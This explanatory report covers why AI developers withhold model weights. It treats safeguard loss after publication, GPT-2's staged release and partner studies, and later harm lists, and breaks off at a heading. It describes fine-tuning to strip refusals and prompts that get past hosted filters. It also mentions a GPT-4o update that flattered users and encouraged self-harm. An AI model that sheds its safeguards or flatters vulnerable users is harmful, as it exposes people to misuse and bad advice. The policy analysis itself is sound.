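# Why AI labs withhold model weights, and the harms they expect from free availability

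## What does a developer give up by publishing a model's weights?

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, among others, have put models on the internet for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Since 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, companies that withhold models have given two main reasons: free availability would help people who want to do harm, and it would end the developer's control over how others use the model.

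Both reasons turn on what a person has after downloading a model, which is a file of numbers called weights.

### Weights, hosted models and downloaded copies

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of stored numbers it uses to predict text. Software turns a text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and calculates a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions become good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open models, calls them "the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". The weights contain nearly everything that an expensive training run produces. The software is fairly generic, so whoever has the weights can run the model.

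Users of a closed model never receive its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text goes to those servers, where a filter may check it before the model computes an answer. A second filter may check the answer before the user sees it. The developer can also keep a record that links the exchange to an account.

A user of an open-weight model downloads the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and runs them on a computer with free software. If the user owns the computer, the request, the computation and the answer all stay on it, and the developer does not learn that any of this happened.

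Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to alter its behaviour or skills, and it takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and because the work runs on their servers, they can inspect the data and refuse a customer. Nobody can do this for open-weight models, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes technical restrictions on fine-tuning them as infeasible.

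### The range of release options

Developers have more than two choices. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the releases of 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model. DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen started here.
2. Gradual or staged release: the developer publishes the model in steps and looks for harm between them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
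3. Hosted access: people use the model through a website or app and can do little more than enter requests and read the results. ChatGPT is an example.
4. Cloud or API access: outside programs can call the model through an application programming interface (API), and the developer may allow extras such as fine-tuning. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way.
5. Downloadable: users get the weights, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
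6. Fully open: the weights, data, code and documentation are all public. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together, is one of these.

Staged release doesn't quite fit the list, since it is a schedule that can end at any of the other levels. Restricted access, where the developer approves users one by one, is not a level either, since the developer can give approved researchers a login to a hosted model or send them the weights. Sending the weights gives the developer much less control, because it cannot stop an approved user from passing the file on. Solaiman still considers this a useful but unreliable barrier.

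A developer's control over a model drops sharply when it publishes the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, draws a line at this point. A developer that keeps the weights private can update filters, watch how people use the model, revoke access or shut the system down, but once the weights are public it can do none of these things to the copies people have made.

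"Open source" is stricter than "open weights". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can replicate and study them. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. The missing parts matter much more to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does than to someone who wants to misuse it, because the weights are enough to run and fine-tune the model.

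### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers train some safeguards against misuse into a model and build others around it. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's July 2026 technical description of a large open-weight model, records some cases in which safeguards on hosted models intervened. The company gave rival models 80 coding tasks, some of which touched on cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and Anthropic's service switched to a fallback model on 13 others. Ten tasks triggered a "cyber guard" on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot was using the models for legitimate benchmarking, so these figures also give some idea of how much safeguards hinder legitimate users.

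Two publications from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describe what happens to such measures when weights are public. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* covers the options a developer still has, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists those it permanently loses. According to AISI, publishing the weights weakens or removes each of six common safeguards.

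| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training leads the model to decline harmful requests | They come with the weights, but users can remove them quickly and cheaply |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block harmful requests and answers | The developer can supply filters with the model; users can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse in the traffic | Lost for private copies, which send nothing back |
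| Identity checks and account bans | The developer decides who gets an account and can close it | Lost, because a copy needs no account |
| Later corrections | The developer changes the model or its filters for every user at once | The developer can publish a better version; old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Stopping downloads slows the spread; existing copies keep working |

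Refusals are the only entry that is part of the model itself, so they are included when the weights are published. But they are a product of training, and anyone with the weights can train the model further to remove them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many users therefore need no skill, since they can download a version somebody else has altered. Refusals and supplied filters still do some good. AISI says filters prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users and give companies something to build into their own products.

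A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than three million times a month.

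Monitoring, filters and bans are marked "lost", but a host can still apply them to people who use an open-weight model through its servers, as many do. AISI writes only that these controls "cannot be universally applied" to open weights. Moonshot AI, for example, sells access to Kimi K3 through its own API, where it can watch traffic and close accounts like any other host. However, it can no longer keep a banned customer from using the model, because the customer can go to another host or run it privately.

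Licences also give developers only limited control. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell the model as a service and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement. A large cloud company will probably comply, because it has a legal department and a reputation to protect. A licence does little to restrain someone who runs a copy in private, and Solaiman notes that developers struggle to enforce licences on downloadable models because they cannot see how people use them.

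Hosted models are not safe either, because users find prompts that get past their safeguards. But the developer can at least notice the attempt, repair the weakness and close the account.

### What hardware still prevents

Published weights are not much use to somebody who cannot run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, whether a developer has released a model, from access, whether a given person has the machines, money and skill to use it. Even when the largest models are released, most people lack the means to run them.

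Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Scaling factors and some parts in finer formats bring the published files to about 1.56 terabytes, the figure that the chip maker AMD gives. An ordinary laptop could not store that much. To run at a useful speed, the model also has to fit in the fast memory of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, it barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s. Only 104 billion of the parameters are used to produce each word or word fragment, which reduces computation but not memory, because the selection changes each time and all the parameters have to be available.

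Buying such equipment is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the GPUs alone cost $200,000 or more for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with about a seventh as many parameters as Kimi K3. Renting requires much less money up front. Hyperstack, a cloud company with a commercial interest in the figure, reports running Kimi K3 on its machines for $64 an hour. Most organised groups and determined individuals could afford that, although renting again involves a company that knows who is paying.

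The hardware barrier has also not risen as models have grown. A compressed form of Llama 3.1 405B needed eight of the best NVIDIA chips of its day, and two years later Kimi K3 also needs eight of the best. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026.

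Hardware hardly limits who can run a small model. A version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer, and at four bits per parameter it would take up about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and works without a signal. Most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to a Hugging Face report summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The count favours old models, which have had longer to collect downloads, and it is a poor measure of how much people use a model. Still, hardware mainly limits private use of the largest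 models, and labs' warnings about severe harm tend to apply to those models too.

### Withholding the weights and withholding the model

"Withholding a model" can mean keeping its weights private or keeping the public from using it at all. Anyone with an account can use Claude Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic is supposed to have its weights. Anthropic was worried by the hacking skill of another model, Mythos, and in April 2026 it gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

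A reason to withhold a model's weights may not be a reason to withhold public access to a hosted version. If the worry is that users will strip out the safeguards, the developer can keep the weights private and still let the public use the hosted model. If the worry is that the model is dangerous even with working safeguards, for instance because a filter cannot reliably tell an attacker's request from a defender's, that is also a reason not to host it for everyone. A year of trouble-free hosted use does not show that the weights are safe to publish, because the hosted model runs with filters, monitoring and bans, and a downloaded copy has none of these unless its user chooses to add them.

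People who can reach a model only through a service lose privacy, can't modify the model freely and can't do some kinds of safety research, but they can still use and test it. When a developer keeps a model entirely to itself, outsiders can't use or test it, and the public has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do.

A developer can move from selected users to general access, and from there to open weights, but it cannot undo that last step. The first two options depend on keeping the weights secure, which developers have not always managed to do. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the service opened. The *International AI Safety Report* says that Llama 3.1 405B also reportedly leaked before Meta's planned release, and it advises developers of closed models to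 plan for leaks.

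## Why did OpenAI withhold GPT-2, and what happened when it was released?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish it in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the text of eight million web pages. Given an opening on a familiar topic such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable continuation about half the time. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

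OpenAI listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or faked social media posts in bulk, and automating spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest version of the model, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the training data.

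OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such models would mean. Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the team was also thinking about GPT-2's successors. Performance had risen steadily with model size, so the team expected much stronger models to follow.

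### The staged release

OpenAI published the rest of the model over the next nine months. It first listed the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected those figures.

| 2019 | Model published | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector |
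| August | 774 million | A report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

At each step, OpenAI weighed how easily people could use the next model to produce coherent text, how soon others would build a similar one, and what misuse it had seen. In May, it judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would achieve little.

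### Who might misuse it

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the release, sorted potential misusers into three tiers:

1. People with little skill or money, who may have an ideological motive or just be curious.
2. People with moderate programming skills and resources, who could build a product such as a spam tool.
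3. Advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers who work for a state.

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone there had done so. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted much of the talk. They also found that programmers had built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord, but they saw little immediate risk of a finished malicious product.

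This was useful evidence about the first two tiers. Groups in the third tier do not plan their operations on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It did know that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers, since a state that wanted a model like GPT-2 could pay to train one. Withholding therefore had the most effect on people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, were unlikely to do much with the model soon. But Solaiman and colleagues expected misuse to require less skill over time, and they worried that someone would build a simple interface that let unskilled people misuse such a model.

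### What the partner studies measured

Four outside research groups studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Two studied bias and the statistical detection of the model's text, and the other two, at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied disinformation and extremism. The standard agreement allowed only non-commercial research and barred partners from passing the model on. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and needed the company's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

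Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In an early experiment, a person selected the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found these stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the same post, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

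A second experiment used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, starting each story from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean ship. A program then removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score out of 10.

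| Model | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference in credibility between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the best stories from the largest one scored higher. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full model. That reasoning is sound for the final release, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public and the full model seemed to add little. But credibility had risen more between the 355-million and 774-million models, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million model in August.

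Many readers noticed errors and believed the stories anyway. None of those who answered an open question about their rating suspected that a machine had written the text, though some called it fake news. The experiment used a single news topic and included no human-written article for comparison, so we can't tell from the 6.91 rating how close GPT-2 came to a journalist. It also measured only belief in one story, whereas a disinformation campaign has to reach people and change what they think or do.

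Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, researchers at Middlebury, tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 for their own purposes. They fine-tuned copies on four collections of text: manifestos by white-supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist works. They had each copy continue the same neutral opening and compared the vocabulary and topics of the results. Each copy quickly picked up the language of its source, and an algorithm could sort the texts by ideology fairly well. Some texts lost coherence, as when the white-supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines.

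This was the most direct test of what publishing weights allows, and the technique worked. The researchers had not yet tested whether anyone found the propaganda convincing, or whether it would save an extremist group effort.

OpenAI also tried to build a defence by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than generate it, to distinguish GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. The detector was right about 95% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI considered this too weak to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, GPT-2 wrote 1% of them, and the detector misjudges 5% of both human and machine-written posts. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or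 more.

Shorter texts were even harder to detect. The detector needed about 70 words to reach 90% accuracy, and many social media posts are shorter than that. Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that large platforms look for other signs of a campaign besides the text, such as many accounts at one internet address or suspicious posting times, which can expose a campaign even when its posts are well written.

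### Labs that followed, and students who copied the model

Several developers were similarly cautious. Hugging Face, which was then building chatbots, withheld the large version of a conversational model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that can both write and detect fake news articles. They published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking each applicant.

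The Grover researchers disagreed with OpenAI about whether the risks of release outweighed the benefits. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that the best of the other detectors could tell Grover's articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, while Grover itself managed 92%. They concluded that publishing strong generators helps defenders. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, added in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that training the largest version cost only $35,000, so a serious adversary would build something bigger. He also thought propagandists would need a lot of human labour to keep such a model on message.

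OpenAI's results weaken the first of these arguments. RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did, so the model that generates a text is not necessarily the best at detecting it. A developer can also help people train detectors by publishing samples of a model's output without its weights, as OpenAI did in May. But researchers need the weights to study how fine-tuning defeats a detector. Several months later the Grover team published its largest model too, because other large models were by then public and it saw "little harm" in doing so.

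Two groups of students set out to reproduce GPT-2 itself. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, used free computing time from Google and spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he would publish his copy on 1 July and invited people to change his mind. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes him at length, an hour-long conversation with OpenAI staff left him unconvinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, then persuaded him by arguing that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not publish.

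His copy was poor. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, Leahy reports that it had a perplexity of 109 on a standard test where GPT-2 scored 8.6. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. He doubted that his copy could write as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Withholding it therefore kept nothing dangerous off the internet, though he thought someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better copy. The failure also shows that reproducing a model from a paper was harder than it looked, since Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the paper as closely as he could.

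Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, succeeded in replicating GPT-2 by adapting the Grover team's published code. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues report that the training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, provided by Google, and that their 1.5-billion-parameter model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most tests. They published the weights in August, more than two months before OpenAI did. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

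OpenAI's decision kept a model of GPT-2's quality from the public for about six months, and the last part of the staged release protected very little. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Clark now suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies than publishing it would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can test that, but both student projects began as responses to the decision.

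### The dispute over the decision

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers saw withholding GPT-2 as a smart precaution, while others saw it as a publicity stunt. Some critics thought GPT-2 was not special, since it was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for offering a bullet-point list of risks without a rigorous assessment. OpenAI had also let a few journalists try the full model but refused access to academics, who could have checked its claims. EFF rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, because no manufacturer could fix society's exposure to fake text and OpenAI had set no date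 for publication. EFF also feared that other companies would use the decision as an excuse to publish less.

OpenAI partly addressed these complaints. By November it had published the full model, the partner studies and its own threat assessment. But this work, which might have justified withholding the model, came after the decision to do so, and Clark concedes that the team did too few experiments. For example, it had tested fake news but had done nothing to support the claim about impersonation.

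Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that secrecy was the wrong response to a deceptive technology such as GPT-2. Knowing about a destructive technology, such as nuclear weapons, does not protect anyone from it, but people who know that Photoshop can fake photographs are harder to fool. He therefore wanted the public to learn as much as possible about machine-written text. He also thought that GPT-2's samples were too incoherent to misuse, and pointed to OpenAI's showcase story, in which a unicorn has four horns.

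The Cornell results count against that last point, since readers forgave many errors. People can also learn from published samples that machines write plausible text, even if nobody publishes the weights. Zhang's stronger practical suggestion was that OpenAI commit to a release date, which would give the public time to adjust without making researchers wait indefinitely.

Two weeks later, Eric Zelikman (2019) defended the lab in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When someone flooded a US regulator with comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording revealed the fraud. GPT-2 could write thousands of different comments, and its trouble with long texts would not matter because the comments were short. Zelikman expected a copy to appear online within months, but he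 thought the delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond and make researchers discuss the question while the stakes were low.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, saw merit in both positions and did not know whether OpenAI should publish. The day after the announcement, he estimated that reproducing the model would cost $50,000 to $100,000, which proved about right. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, welcomed the extra time to prepare. But he thought a foreign government was the most likely serious misuser and could easily afford that sum, while many of the people who might build defences could not.

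Howard's point about cost is the hardest for OpenAI's defenders to answer. The delay could help only if people used the extra time, and it mainly produced the detector, the partner studies and a discussion of publication norms. These were worth having, but none of them stopped a capable adversary.

### Nine months without observed misuse

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had used the smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry and games. Other developers had already released larger language models. OpenAI said it was finishing the staged release partly to give the field a complete test case, and it still considered staged release useful for more powerful models.

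OpenAI had publicized GPT-2's potential for abuse, and anyone could download a smaller version of it. Over the nine months, people on the forums where misuse seemed most likely discussed it but produced no working tools. This is fair evidence that people with little skill could not quickly exploit the smaller models.

The nine months with little sign of misuse are much weaker evidence about the full model, which OpenAI had withheld. The 774-million-parameter version had been public for only about three months, and the full model not at all, apart from the Brown copy. OpenAI would have seen little misuse whether withholding had prevented harm or there had been little harm to prevent. Covert misuse would also have been easy to miss. OpenAI could not see how people used downloaded models or what intelligence services were doing, and detectors failed on short text and on text from fine-tuned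 models.

Five years after the full release, Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had occurred, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and with less serious effects than the team had feared. This is one well-placed participant's judgement, not a systematic count, but it suggests that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. Clark thinks the team went wrong by imagining what a malicious version of OpenAI would do. Few groups have that much skill, and misuse became common only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology simple to use. He thinks the most disruptive use so far has been filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which the 2019 list had left out.

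## Which harms have labs named since then, and how has the list changed?

For about five years after GPT-2, developers that held back a model mostly worried about deception by text, picture or voice. By 2024 OpenAI was also writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting trouble with misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend. The table lists the main cases, and its last column shows whether the developer withheld only the weights or prevented people from using the model at all.

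| Date | Model | What the developer withheld | From whom | Harm it named | Weights or any access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Weights | The public | Harassment, spam, radicalisation, astroturfing | Weights |
| 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Code and a demo | The public | Misuse, social stereotypes | Any access |
| 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Use of the model, at first | All but a limited number of trusted users | Deceptive and otherwise harmful images | Any access, at first |
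| 2023 | VALL-E (Microsoft) | The model | Outside researchers and the public | Impersonation, fooling voice identification | Any access |
| 2023 | Voicebox (Meta) | Model and code | The public | Misuse | Any access |
| 2024 | BASE TTS (Amazon) | An open-source release | The public | Imitation of people's voices | Weights |
| 2024 | Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Cloning a voice from a sample | All but a few testers | Misuse of synthetic voices | Any access to cloning |
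| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Use of the model | All but selected organisations | Hacking | Any access |
| August–September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | The release, then only its strongest hacking abilities | The public, then all but trusted testers | Hacking | Any access |

Only the GPT-3 and BASE TTS cases are plainly about weights, though labs still cared about whether to release them. Solaiman found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' more powerful language models. Once keeping weights private was normal, labs had little reason to announce it, and they tended to explain themselves only when they withheld something more. Their general statements about open weights are therefore a better guide to their reasons than the notes on any single model.

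### GPT-3 as a service

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much stronger successor to GPT-2, only through an API, and gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would pay for its research. The models were so large that few organisations could run them, so a hosted service would reach smaller businesses. Through the API, OpenAI could also respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

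The harms on OpenAI's list had hardly changed since 2019, but OpenAI now had ways to act on them. Customers had to pass a review before launching an application, and OpenAI asked how risky and open-ended the application was and who would use it. It was most wary of applications that let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt. It could require customers to limit the length of outputs, filter them or have a person check them, and could cut off customers who broke the rules.

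OpenAI argued that nobody could predict how people would use GPT-3, so the company wanted to be able to change its mind. It did not present new evidence that people were misusing language models. Uncertainty is a reasonable argument for starting with an API, but it applies to almost any new model and does not indicate when the weights would be safe to publish. OpenAI later published the weights of some other models, including CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Both mainly interpret existing material, so they are less useful to a forger or a spammer.

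### Image generators

In 2022, Google announced Imagen, a model that makes realistic pictures from written descriptions, but released neither its code nor a public demo. Google Research's *Imagen* mentions "potential risks of misuse" without naming any, but is much more specific about bias. Google had trained the model partly on LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions that contains pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In internal tests, the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

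A user can get a stereotyped picture just by innocently asking for a nurse or an engineer. Withholding Imagen keeps such pictures from spreading, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring the bias. Google acknowledged the value of outside audits and said it would look for a way to allow them. In the meantime, the public saw only what Google selected. The interactive demonstration on its web page offered a panda, two cats, a dog and a raccoon. Google's own tests had found that Imagen did worse on pictures of people.

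OpenAI was more concerned about fakes. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), its paper on DALL-E 2, warns that generated images were losing the traces that identified them as fake, which would make it easier to mistake them for real photographs, or real photographs for fakes.

In April 2022 OpenAI let a limited number of trusted users try DALL·E 2. By 18 May they had made more than three million images (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or fewer than two in every 10,000 images downloaded or shared. OpenAI had also asked users not to share realistic pictures containing faces while it worked on the model's biases. It then began to admit up to 1,000 people a week, and opened a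 wider beta in July.

These figures supported a wider hosted release but not publishing the weights, because OpenAI had chosen the first users and filtered their requests. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes further measures, such as techniques to prevent the model from generating realistic faces of real people.

OpenAI also warned that even a harmless preview could "motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies", according to a press article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent this, because the demonstration itself attracts competitors, as seems to have happened with GPT-2.

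### Voice cloning

Voice models gave labs a narrower and more concrete worry about impersonation. In January 2023 Microsoft described VALL-E, which could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) reports a test with 40 speakers, in which listeners rated how much each imitation resembled the real person. VALL-E averaged 4.38 on a five-point scale, close to the 4.5 for real recordings of the same people and well above the 3.45 for YourTTS, an earlier model that anyone could already use. The test did not measure whether the imitations would fool a relative on the telephone or a bank's security system.

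Microsoft warned that VALL-E could be used to impersonate a particular speaker or for "spoofing voice identification", which means tricking a system that recognises people by their voices. It suggested building a detector for the model's output. *VALL-E 2* (2024) repeats both warnings and adds that a version for real-world use should check that speakers have approved the use of their voices, though someone running a private copy could skip that check. Neither risk statement mentions withholding the model, so misuse may not have been Microsoft's only reason for withholding it.

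In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Meta withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. Meta was not opposed to sharing weights in general, since four months earlier it had released its LLaMA language models to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Voicebox's main part had 330 million parameters (*Voicebox*, 2023), slightly fewer than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published in May 2019, so few people would have lacked the hardware to run a downloaded copy.

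Such secrecy also limited the Voicebox team's own evaluation. The team could not include VALL-E in its listening tests because Microsoft had not made the model available, so it relied partly on scores that Microsoft had reported.

Amazon gave the clearest statement about weights. *BASE TTS* (2024) describes a speech model that can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, and says the company "decided against open-sourcing this model as a precautionary measure". Amazon also saw benefits, including for speakers of languages with few digital resources, but did not try to measure the benefits or the danger.

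OpenAI's Voice Engine shows that a lab can sell part of what a model does and withhold the rest. OpenAI developed the model in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT. In spring 2024 it revealed that the same model could copy anyone's voice from a 15-second sample, but it limited that function to small-scale tests because of "the potential for synthetic voice misuse" (quoted by the data blog FlowingData, 2024). OpenAI still had not decided whether to offer voice cloning widely when it published *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* in June 2024.

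### Hacking and biological weapons join the list

By then, people at OpenAI were also giving a more general reason to keep weights private. In a 2023 talk at Stanford, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and at the time chief scientist, called open-sourcing "a great thing" for less capable models, but said that at some point models would be so capable that publishing them would be "obviously irresponsible". The talk appears in *Open source vs closed source AI* (2024), from STVP, the university's entrepreneurship programme. Sutskever did not say where that point lies and, in this part of the talk, did not tie it to a particular harm.

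OpenAI was more specific in March 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for comments on open weights. OpenAI (2024) described its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for severe dangers. It covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion tailored to individuals; and models that operate on their own. Of these, only persuasion closely resembled the worries of 2019.

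OpenAI supported its case for closed weights with one incident, in which it and Microsoft found and disrupted hackers working for several states who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. OpenAI wrote that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with the company. This is better evidence of the value of monitoring than anything OpenAI had offered for GPT-2. It shows that OpenAI could stop these groups from using its service, but it doesn't show how much the models had helped them.

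OpenAI did not think there was enough evidence to say how likely catastrophic harm was, or how soon it might come. Its study had found that GPT-4 added no significant risk of biological attack, and it rated none of its models as especially dangerous. So in 2024 catastrophic misuse was mainly a reason to prepare for future models. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that it rated "high" or "critical" unless safeguards brought the risk down to "medium". It also suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to models that could help hackers, so that the operators could improve their defences first.

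### Claude Mythos Preview

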